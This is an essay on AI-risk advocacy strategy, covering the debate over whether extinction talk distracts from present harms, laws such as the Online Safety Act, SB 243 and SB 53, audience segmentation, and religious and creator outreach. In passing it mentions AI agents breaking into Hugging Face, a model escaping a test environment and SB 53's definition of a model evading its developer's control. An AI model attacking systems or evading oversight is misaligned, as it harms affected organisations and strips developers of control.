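Campaigners care which AI risk they lead with partly because they expect *carry-over*, the effect that attention to one kind of AI risk has on concern or policy about another. Researchers who study biased algorithms or exploited workers have complained since 2023 that talk of extinction distracts from harms that are already happening. Some people who fear extinction campaign on chatbots and jobs, hoping that public anger will produce laws that also guard against catastrophe. A large experiment has tested part of the complaint, but the only evidence on whether the second strategy works is a few laws, most of them recent.

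### The distraction charge

Three days after the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 called for a pause, the Distributed AI Research Institute published a reply (DAIR, 2023) by the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the dangers of language models. They thought it dangerous for people to distract themselves with "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". Companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data and gathering power into a few hands, and they complained that the letter addressed none of this. They also thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines. Their complaint was a little unfair, because they agreed with the letter's proposal for watermarking synthetic media.

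Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and the linguist Emily Bender applied the charge to regulators in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argued that reports from AI companies direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios, while real systems contribute to wrongful arrests and help employers underpay their staff. They dismissed machines going rogue as a fantasy, which is harder to do since the Hugging Face break-in. But their charge doesn't depend on that dismissal, because a real future danger can draw attention away from present ones too.

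The charge spread quickly. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes it, quotes a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. The bioethicist Jecker (2024) argued that talk of existential risk diverts attention from sharing AI's risks and benefits fairly. More recently, critics have accused AI companies of diverting attention on purpose. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts them with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who answered bad news about their product by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies instead fill the debate with future risks. Bender told the BBC much the same in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

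The critics are right only if talk of extinction causes the neglect, rather than just coinciding with it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers several ways this might happen. One is that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the investment and frightened people. Another is that it gives technology executives a platform. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, but doubts that talk of extinction made them prominent. It also finds that companies' recent statements show plenty of concern about immediate harms, because those are the harms that damage their brands.

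### Five headlines about doom

Some critics say that talk of existential risk distracts the public from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Each participant in the main groups saw five news headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines were all about existential risk, another's about immediate harms and a third's about AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone or politics.

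Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction charge is right, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

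| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
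| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

(The p-value is how often chance alone would produce a change at least this large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses at once.)

Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from what the critics predict, though only one of the six is clearly more than chance. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact, which narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If the fall is real, it is the kind of distraction the critics describe, since a biased hiring program could easily seem minor to someone who has just read five headlines about the end of humanity. The third experiment did not replicate it. That experiment was larger, and each person rated every statement instead of one picked at random, so its estimate is probably better. Its p-value suggests that a true fall of more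 than about 0.2 points is unlikely. The paper's title slightly overstates what the second experiment showed, but the evidence as a whole supports it.

Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harms include extinction and immediate ones include misinformation. They were probably not using the impact scale to compare the size of the harms, which is a reason not to read too much into small changes in those ratings.

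Like most polls, the ratings also didn't require people to choose between worries. The critics are concerned about limited resources, such as front-page space and legislators' time. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the outcomes and to support a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their paper doesn't give the results. Participants also read the headlines in a few minutes, whereas the critics are complaining about years of coverage. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes claims only that the discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

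*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, sensibly treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that concern about one kind of AI risk distracts individuals from the other, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' agendas. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

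The evidence from governments and funders in 2023, when the extinction warnings were loudest, is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and workers' rights as well as dangerous capabilities. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four discussions about risk were on subjects close to existential risk. The government said other international bodies were already handling bias and misinformation. A critic could fairly answer that leaving issues to other bodies is how they get crowded out. None of this shows what would have happened without the extinction warnings.

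### From a child's death to a safety test

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could also have helped show whether concern about immediate harms carries over to existential risk, since one group read only about immediate harms. The paper plots that group's answers but doesn't estimate how much the headlines changed its concern about existential risk. Campaigners who lead with immediate harms don't strictly need concern to carry over, however. Trippenbach and colleagues are counting on laws prompted by immediate harms to help with existential risk too.

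Their route starts with something like the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. The public is angry, and so are people with other complaints about AI, such as lost jobs or fake images. Politicians hear from all of them at once and want to be seen acting, which Trippenbach and colleagues call "policy demand". A politician could respond with a rule about chatbots and suicide, but the problem also justifies broader measures:

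- compulsory safety testing before release
- independent audits
- legal liability for developers
- transparency duties, with protection for whistleblowers

A government that adopts these rules has to hire people who understand AI, give them powers to demand documents, and decide which companies the rules cover. It could plausibly use the same staff and powers later against more serious dangers, but it would need different tests. Testing how a chatbot replies to a suicidal teenager doesn't show whether the underlying model would break out of a test environment. Adding a test for that to an existing regulatory system should be easier than creating the system, but it is a separate political decision, and the parents who won the original law may have no interest in it.

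Trippenbach and colleagues call public anger about everyday harms necessary but not sufficient, and admit that the route could stop short of broader AI regulation. A government might put age limits on chatbots, or require parental controls and warnings, which could calm the public without giving any regulator new abilities. Industry might also portray the campaign as a moral panic. Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners can avoid both outcomes by presenting each harm as evidence that AI in general needs governing, and by continuing to push after the first law passes.

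Such anger has led to several existing laws. The law in the last row of the table began instead with warnings about catastrophe.

| Measure | What people were worried about | What it requires | Does it reach frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act, 2023 | Harmful material online, especially for children | Platforms and search services must assess and reduce illegal content and harm to children | Only as part of a service the act covers, such as some chatbots |
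| California's SB 243, 2025 | Chatbots and teenage suicide | Companion chatbots need a procedure for suicidal users and extra protections for minors | Only through companion products built on them |
| Local data-centre restrictions | Electricity bills, water, noise | Developers must change, delay or abandon a building | No, but they can limit the computing power available |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Catastrophic risk | Large developers must publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and not punish whistleblowers | Yes |

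### Molly Russell and the Online Safety Act

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, killed herself in 2017 after Instagram and other services had shown her large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm. Her father, Ian Russell, began speaking publicly about the platforms in 2019. In 2022 a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. By then the argument had moved from particular posts to how companies designed their services, and the act Parliament passed in 2023 reflects this. The act requires companies to assess the risks of a service, reduce them, and reassess before any significant change to its design. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide revenue.

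This case is encouraging for people who hope that narrow harms will lead to broad rules. People campaigning about Instagram in 2019 weren't thinking of ChatGPT, but in 2024 Ofcom told companies that the act already covered some chatbots. After the outcry over Grok, the government moved to extend it to the rest. The act has survived a repeal petition with more than half a million signatures and accusations of censorship from Reform UK, probably because few politicians want to vote against protecting children.

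But all of this growth has covered more of the same kinds of harm. Companies carry out their own risk assessments, which are about illegal content and children. A company that trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally isn't offering a service to anyone in Britain, so the act would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face. One death also does not by itself explain the act's breadth, because ministers were under pressure over terrorist material and online abuse at the same time.

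The act was also slow. Its main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025, nearly eight years after Molly Russell died. An advocate who expects superintelligence within five years can't plan on a law that takes eight years and then needs to be extended.

### Chatbots in California

California moved faster. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Adam Raine died in California the following year. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025. The law requires a companion chatbot to tell users it is an AI if they could reasonably think otherwise, and to refer suicidal users to a crisis service. If the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue, and companies will have to tell the state how often they make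 crisis referrals.

This is close to the outcome Trippenbach and colleagues feared. The right to sue and the reports are small versions of the liability and transparency on their list, but the law doesn't require safety testing before release. An earlier draft required regular outside audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement. On the day Newsom signed the law, he vetoed a stronger bill that would have allowed children to use companion chatbots only if the chatbots weren't foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. That bill would have put the burden of showing safety on the company, which is what many people worried about extinction want for frontier models.

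Two weeks earlier, Newsom had signed SB 53, which does cover the most powerful models. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control and killing more than 50 people. Public anger about chatbots may have made legislators readier to vote for any AI bill, but SB 53 grew out of efforts to regulate frontier models, not out of the chatbot law. It came from the senator behind SB 1047 and from a panel of experts that Newsom set up after vetoing that bill.

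Court rulings could end up covering more kinds of AI than the legislation does. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed Setzer's mother to proceed with claims that the chatbot was a defective product. If courts come to treat AI systems as products, product liability will apply to more than companion chatbots for teenagers. But liability is a weak defence against the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and an extinction would leave no one to sue.

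### Data centres and the fight over state laws

Opposition to data centres affects frontier AI only as a side effect. A county council can refuse planning permission because of water or noise, but it has no say over which AI models are trained there. Opponents stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in the United States in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Delays on this scale might slow the whole industry a little, unless the companies build elsewhere. If residents also won a public register of large data centres and their electricity use, it could help governments find the chips that a treaty like MIRI's would have to monitor, though nobody seems to be campaigning on data centres for that reason.

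The best evidence of carry-over is the Senate's 99–1 vote in the summer of 2025 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who led the opposition at the end, was concerned about children online and AI copies of musicians' voices. But the moratorium would also have threatened state rules on frontier models. People trying to protect children and musicians therefore helped preserve states' ability to pass laws like SB 53, which addresses catastrophic risk and was enacted less than three months later.

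Opponents of regulation appear to have learned from this. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law overriding them. Under the order, the draft should exempt state laws on child safety and, for the most part, on data centres, the two subjects that most reliably mobilise the public. A politician who gives way on the issues voters are angry about can then remove the rules on frontier models with little political risk, and a campaign that never mentioned those rules will have given its supporters no reason to object.

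### Leicht's objection

Leicht described a similar danger in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. People join a movement for a vague idea and a specific demand, he argues, and they feel betrayed if the leaders change the demand. AI safety has to keep changing its demands because the technology keeps changing. His example is a movement built around a limit on training runs above roughly 10²⁵ operations, which he says would already be unworkable. The Sanders and Casar bills of 2026 use the same number. Their sponsors could reply that a halt is meant to set a low limit, but the reuse of the number suggests how long a figure can stay in use in politics.

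Supporters also cannot see whether they are making progress. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everybody could count the deaths, but nobody can observe whether the chance of extinction has fallen. Leicht expects a movement without such a measure to drift towards causes with more popular appeal, such as hostility to technology companies. Politicians could then satisfy it with any law that sounds tough on AI. SB 243 suggests he is right that a law can respond to public anger while doing little about the largest risks.

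Leicht also thinks organisers could spoil the support that already exists. He says senators rejected the moratorium because the opposition looked like genuine public feeling. If donors concerned about AI safety had spent the previous year building a movement on the populist right, supporters of the moratorium could have called the opposition manufactured. The public might also blame respectable experts for what protesters do. Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates, but Leicht notes that this depends on whether people can tell them apart, which is difficult if the same donors pay for both.

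Leicht would prefer a number of narrow groups, each speaking for people with a real stake in one issue. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against AI-generated sexual images of children, and he suggests similar groups for workers and artists. This is much closer to leading with proximate harms than the title of his essay implies. Trippenbach and colleagues agree with him that a mass movement specifically for AI safety is a bad idea, but they disagree with him about whether anyone should join the separate causes. Leicht thinks joining them allows one cause to capture another. Trippenbach and colleagues think each group will otherwise settle for a small law on its own issue.

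Leicht wrote that AI safety had no goal as ambitious as Britain leaving the European Union, which united people who agreed on little else. That premise now looks weak, because a ban on superintelligence is at least that ambitious and within two months had attracted support from both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. A ban would also need less revision than a limit on computing power, although lawmakers would still have to define superintelligence. Leicht's point about manufactured support has held up better, because no movement had to arrange the events behind the jump in salience in September 2026.

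Transformer's essay on ordinary people in the movement takes the opposite view, that the field may not get what it wants without a broader base. Transformer has also reported a suggestion that the scattered groups meet regularly until they find a common aim, though it adds that many people doubt they would. Currently, a Hollywood writer on strike over AI and a researcher writing about superintelligence have little to do with each other.

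*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* proposes opposition to concentrated power as the common aim, and recommends that advocates discuss it in unions, churches and town halls. This is a good candidate because DAIR objected to concentrated power in its reply to the pause letter, and people who fear extinction also worry about a few executives controlling superintelligence. It might satisfy both sides of the argument about distraction, but they could still disagree about the remedy. Someone who mainly objects to monopoly may want to break up the largest AI companies, while someone who mainly fears a race to superintelligence may not want more competitors in it.

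## Which audiences respond to which message, and from whom?

An argument about concentrated power may appeal to union members but put off technology investors. Campaigners with little money want to know in advance who is ready to listen, and some pollsters try to tell them by sorting the public into groups.

### Sorting people by their answers

*Segmentation* divides people by their attitudes rather than by age or sex, because two women of fifty can hold opposite views of AI. Survey respondents can be plotted as dots on a chart, where the horizontal axis shows how fast they think AI is moving and the vertical axis shows how far they trust the government to control it. Dots close together represent people with similar attitudes, so a researcher draws a line round them and names the group.

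Trippenbach and colleagues explain how the Seismic Foundation did this with its June 2025 survey of five countries. Respondents placed themselves between two opposed statements on each of 15 questions. The researchers combined questions whose answers tended to rise and fall together, so that several questions on one subject wouldn't dominate the result. They then fitted a *mixture model*, which treats respondents as dots in overlapping clouds and estimates how likely each person is to belong to each cloud. They settled on 20 clouds using a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra clouds. From these they picked five whose members were inclined to take political action and were either worried about AI or felt their jobs were exposed to it.

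The paper concentrates on two of the five groups. Seismic estimates that there are 20.2 million *Tech-Positive Urbanites* across the five countries, or very roughly 4% of adults. They are well educated, use AI a lot and would trust it with their finances, but they are much more worried than average about their own jobs. They are twice as likely as other people to say AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. They also join protests much more often than other people.

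The 31.2 million *World Guardians* are more affluent, slightly older and socially progressive. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs but worry about everyone else. Among them, 57% are concerned about AI making decisions in war, 54% about it making decisions in politics and 49% about it replacing human relationships. They vote and sign petitions, and 60% think AI has too little regulation.

Given what each group worries about, an advocate might reasonably talk to Urbanites about their jobs and to Guardians about autonomous weapons. This is a guess, because the paper breaks down its message test results by age, sex and vote, not by segment.

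### Six British mindsets

Diffusion's *What the UK public thinks about AI*, also known as the UK AI Compass, divides British adults into six "mindsets" based on a YouGov survey from December 2025.

| Mindset | Share of adults | Concerned about AI | Have used AI | Other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16% | 27% | 81% | Two-thirds are men; the only group in which most people think AI's pace is about right |
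| Hopeful Regulators | 13% | 46% | 83% | Want strong rules, and 38% trust the government on AI |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16% | 81% | 82% | Highly educated; 40% would vote Green |
| Uncertain Middle | 11% | 62% | 44% | A quarter can't say whether they are excited or concerned |
| Alarmed Populists | 20% | 97% | 52% | Only 3% trust the government to control AI; split between the Greens and Reform UK |
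| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24% | 83% | 31% | Two-thirds are over 55; 40% would vote Reform |

Pragmatic Sceptics use AI about as much as Market Optimists but are three times as likely to be worried about it. Advocates who assume that understanding AI will make people worry are mistaken, as are companies that assume it will reassure them.

Diffusion also had respondents rate five policy messages moment by moment. The highest-scoring messages named who was responsible, what was at stake and what should happen next. Hopeful messages without a named person or plan did well at first but much worse once people thought about them. Reining in the power of technology billionaires was the only frame tested that appealed to both Green and Reform voters. This supports campaigning against concentrated power, although a voter who wants to rein in billionaires may have no view on superintelligence.

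People with different mindsets also use different media. Two-thirds of Disengaged Traditionalists, the largest group in the country, are on Facebook, but only 5% are on Reddit, compared with nearly a third of Pragmatic Sceptics. A campaign that runs only on the websites its staff like could miss most Disengaged Traditionalists.

### Will the groups last?

Diffusion took its method partly from Yale's *Six Americas*, which sorts Americans by their views on climate change. Yale has used the same six categories since 2008, but their sizes have changed a lot. The "Alarmed" fell from 18% of Americans in late 2008 to 10% in January 2010. If views on AI change similarly, the descriptions of each group may stay useful for years while the percentages go out of date within a year. Both AI surveys predate the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, so some of the Uncertain Middle have probably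 made up their minds by now.

Seismic's groups look less stable than Diffusion's. A mixture model can use several clusters to fit one large, skewed group, and with 10,000 respondents the penalty for adding another cluster is small, so 20 groups may describe the data well even if there aren't 20 kinds of people. The model also estimates how likely each person is to belong to each group, but the researchers then assigned everyone to their most likely group, even if another was almost as likely. And because they chose five of the 20 groups for being unusually worried or active, those five would probably look less unusual in a second survey. The Seismic Foundation has also used different names for its groups. In July 2025 it was writing about "Globalist Guardians", who appear to be the same people as the World Guardians.

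Diffusion says its mindsets predict people's policy views better than any single demographic does. This is not very surprising, because it built the mindsets from attitudes to AI, and someone who says AI is moving too fast will naturally favour slowing it down.

### Age, sex and votes

Demographic groups are cruder, but they are useful because campaigners can buy a list of voters over 65, which they can't do for Pragmatic Sceptics. In Seismic's American message test, people aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs. Most of them have retired, so the result suggests that people can care a great deal about jobs other than their own. Trippenbach and colleagues think they were worrying as grandparents. Messages about children also came second among people without children, and did better with women than with men. This fits Diffusion's British survey, in which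 children's safety had the widest gap between the sexes of any concern, at 14 percentage points.

People aged 25 to 34 were the most receptive to messages about inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health. But both themes were weak overall. According to the paper, jobs and children did better in every group, so even young adults responded better to messages about jobs than to messages about inequality.

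Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to an outlook that emphasises security. But Trump voters were older than average, so the two findings may partly reflect the same effect. With 1,063 respondents, six themes and many subgroups, some differences will be due to chance. The pattern for children is the most believable because several groups share it and the British survey is consistent with it.

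### Churches, mosques and temples

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, to AI. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) gives its signing date as May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended industrial workers. According to Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026), the encyclical attacks the power of large technology companies and warns about inequality and democracy.

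The Pope appeals to human dignity. Every generation, he writes, must help make a world where "the dignity of every person is safeguarded", as quoted in *Pope urges humanity to build a civilization of love* (United States Conference of Catholic Bishops, 2026). Most Catholics accept this before hearing anything about AI, which makes it an excellent shared-values opening. It also doesn't specify a remedy, and a bishop could go on from dignity to discuss wages, autonomous weapons or extinction.

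The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which organised the pause letter and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, has been reaching out to religious communities. FLI's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* argues that about 84% of the world's people follow a traditional religion but have almost no say in decisions about AI. Its staff have met Christian and Muslim leaders in Nigeria, African bishops in Nairobi, Latter-day Saints in Salt Lake City and Hindu thinkers in Haridwar. At the Vatican in 2024, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, asked the Church to distinguish helpful AI tools from the "hubristic pursuit of a digital god". That phrase turns a technical worry about control into a warning against idolatry, which is already familiar to believers.

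The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also offered religious groups grants of $30,000 to $300,000, up to $1.5 million in total. In its *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, FLI invites them to consider "the dignity of work", religious liberty and the protection of lonely or vulnerable people, as well as extinction. As a model, it quotes a letter in which American evangelical leaders told President Trump they wanted AI that helps cure diseases but not "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Grant recipients include a network of about 350 churches, a coalition of Islamic scholars and a project at Wheaton College to teach pastors about the spiritual and psychological dangers of AI companions.

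Applicants had to propose moral "red lines" that AI must not cross. FLI lets them choose the lines, but a congregation that sees no need for any presumably wouldn't get a grant, so the projects are weaker evidence of what believers think than they might appear. FLI lists events and recipients but doesn't report what congregants did afterwards. The Wheaton project could also leave pastors worried about chatbots but no more interested in superintelligence than before.

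### Bannon, Rice, unions and parents

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 attracted Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck and Susan Rice partly because it contains so little. Its condition of "strong public buy-in" appeals to people's right to be consulted. The preamble mentions freedom, dignity and national security as well as extinction, so a conservative who fears rule by a technological elite and a former national security adviser can each find a reason to support it.

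FLI then helped a similar coalition agree on much more. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, says its members wrote a declaration at several workshops and approved it in New Orleans. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) sets out 33 principles, one of which is a prohibition on superintelligence. Bannon, Beck and Rice signed again, along with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the president of the National Association of Evangelicals.

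Conservatives and progressives can find different values in it. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, wants AI to work for "the good of the family, the good of the American worker". A progressive may be more interested in the preamble's warning about "ever more power in unaccountable institutions", though many conservatives would agree with that too.

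The trade union signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's main union federation. The preamble describes people "replaced as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions", and one principle is that AI's benefits should be "shared broadly". Actors had already fought over digital replicas in their 2023 strike. Unions would be valuable allies because they have members, local meetings and experience of getting people to turn up, all of which the AI safety movement lacks. But union leaders can sign a declaration without their members knowing about it.

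Parents' groups such as Parents RISE! also signed, as did Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. The declaration appeals to the protection of children, whom companies must not "exploit" through emotional attachment to a chatbot. Another principle goes further than California's SB 243 and would require companies to test chatbots for increased suicidal thoughts before release, as they would test a drug. The declaration includes both Garcia's demand and a ban on superintelligence, so at least on paper it makes the connection that campaigners on immediate harms are supposed to make.

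The agreement may break down when a law is drafted. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, noted that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), which carries a Washington Post report, points out that the new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. FLI's own poll of 1,004 likely voters found 69% in favour of prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe, but answering a poll takes even less commitment than signing.

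### Does it matter who is speaking?

In the 1940s Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues found that American voters were influenced less by the mass media than by well-informed people they knew. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is still true, and that online personalities now play some of the same role. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives some support. Americans trusted themselves and their own circle to use AI responsibly, but on balance distrusted AI companies (−14), news organisations (−22) and the federal government (−28). But the question was about using AI, and people can trust someone to use it responsibly without believing that person's predictions about it.

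To isolate the messenger's effect, a researcher has to give people the same text under different names. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss did this with Yale students in 1951. They attributed one article, on whether an atomic submarine could yet be built, to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, the net share of students who moved towards the article's view was 23% when they trusted the source and about 7% when they didn't. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument better than who had made it.

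If warnings about AI work the same way, a famous scientist's signature may help most on the day it appears. To test this, a researcher could show readers the same paragraph about losing control of AI, attributed to Hinton, a former Anthropic employee, Garcia or a local pastor, and ask them about it right away and again a month later.

In a 2024 Pew survey, 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest, but confidence was higher among Democrats (88%) than Republicans (66%). A speaker from the listener's own political side may be more persuasive. In 2018, Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs found that corrections of false claims about climate change were most persuasive when they came from Republicans, whom people didn't expect to make them. Bannon may be useful to the campaign against superintelligence for the same reason.

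*Company insiders* know things outsiders don't, and people expect them to be specific. A commentary in Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had named no project to shut down, no law to pass and no occasion on which leaders had ignored a warning. That is a fair criticism of someone addressing the general public, although a former employee may not be free to publish internal emails. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that insiders can also be misunderstood. Inside a laboratory, a 10% chance of extinction can be a way of expressing deep uncertainty. To other people, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Insiders who use the figure to express uncertainty should explain that, and those who mean it literally should expect people to ask why they went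 to work there.

*Bereaved parents* such as Garcia need no technical credentials to say what a chatbot did to their child, and companies find it hard to attack them. Their authority doesn't obviously extend to superintelligence. An advocate who asks a mother to vouch for a theory about AI takeover is misusing her grief, unless she has come to believe it herself.

*Clergy* regularly reach people who may never watch a video about AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, which FLI funds for this work, says religious leaders bring "the trust of millions" to the subject. Its *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* describes a pilot with evangelical churches in southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. AI companies want that trust too. According to the Arab Times (2026), religious leaders helped Anthropic write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. FLI's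 own liaison to American faith groups said there was "some aspect of PR" in such approaches by companies, though a congregation might fairly say the same of FLI's outreach.

### Creators, trained and paid

Advocates have also begun to hire people who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for about a dozen experienced online creators, including former climate activists and someone who used to make videos about novels. The fellows had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society, which could include unemployment as well as catastrophe. One of them, Janet Oganah, mostly covers AI and work. About 70% of her audience are women, many of her viewers are in East Africa or the African diaspora, and few are likely to follow a London think tank.

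The main argument for paying creators is reach. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. FLI has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. These numbers don't measure whether viewers changed their minds, and people who watch *SciShow* every week would have seen that episode whatever it was about.

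Creators also have their own opinions. Hank Green, who made the *SciShow* episode, told the Post that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". His doubts may reassure viewers that he hasn't simply sold his opinion, but they also mean that ControlAI, which paid to reach his audience, can't count on him to defend its case afterwards.

Viewers may also not know that a creator was paid. YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotions, and the US Federal Trade Commission tells people who endorse a product to disclose any payment clearly. The commission wrote that guidance with commercial advertising in mind, so how it applies is less clear when a charity sponsors a video about public policy. Viewers also wouldn't learn from a label on one video that its maker had been through a fellowship. The Post's report doesn't say how the videos were labelled.

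Disclosing sponsorship probably does some harm to how a message is received. In 2020 Martin Eisend and colleagues pooled experiments on sponsored content and found that people who saw a disclosure were more likely to recognise an attempt at persuasion and thought somewhat less of the brand and the source. Concealment could do more harm, because opponents are already looking for it. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, according to Fortune (2025). The timing doesn't fit his claim, since nearly all of the rise in Pew's measure of concern came before FLI started funding creators, and the movement's donors had spent most of the previous decade trying to influence elite institutions. But a viewer who discovers an undeclared payment may believe the claim without checking the dates.

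The same issue can arise without anyone paying for a video. The critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt objects that *The AI Doc* presents Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, as standing between the pessimists and the optimists. His organisation had received $500,000 from FLI for work that included "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. The grant doesn't show that Harris is insincere, since funders usually support people who already agree with them, but a viewer would still want to know about it before treating him as a neutral guide.

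## Can these messages mislead or backfire?

A viewer who learns who paid for a film may feel deceived even if everything in it was true. An advocate who takes no money can cause the same feeling by leaving out her main concern. Suppose the woman at the school gate fears extinction far more than anything else, but talks to the father only about chatbots that harm children. He signs her petition for independent testing. A month later he sees that she has also signed a call for a worldwide halt to AI development, and he wonders what he was supporting when he signed her petition.

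### Is it honest to begin with something else?

An advocate who starts with chatbots and gets to extinction five minutes later has only chosen an order for her explanation, which has to start somewhere. Her listener hears her whole view before she asks him for anything. The order matters more if he signs something before hearing about extinction.

An advocate who never mentions extinction leaves something out, but people do this constantly without wronging anyone. A vegetarian who gave up meat for the animals' sake can recommend a bean stew to a friend because it is cheap. However, the philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that listeners assume a speaker is telling them as much as the conversation calls for, so a true statement can mislead. A father who hears an advocate talk about chatbots for ten minutes will assume that chatbots are her main worry.

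An advocate who says that chatbots keep her awake at night, when her real worry is something else, deceives her listener about her motive, even if all her facts about chatbots are right.

People who defend leaving extinction out can argue that the father's own reasons are good enough. Independent testing might protect his children whether or not she is right about superintelligence, and no coalition would form if each member had to state every motive. She may also care about both dangers. Sherman told Transformer on the record that he wants to approach the subject of extinction by "side roads", so he is hardly hiding it, although the parents he hopes to recruit probably haven't read the interview.

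The objection is that the father is supporting a campaign without knowing its further aims. She may later count his signature as support for a much stronger law. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, has said that outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust the AI safety field's stated motives, because acting on them often looks just like seeking power. Leaving out the main motive makes this even harder. ControlAI's leaders prefer candour, and Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, says that people who advised it to focus on "current issues" were wrong.

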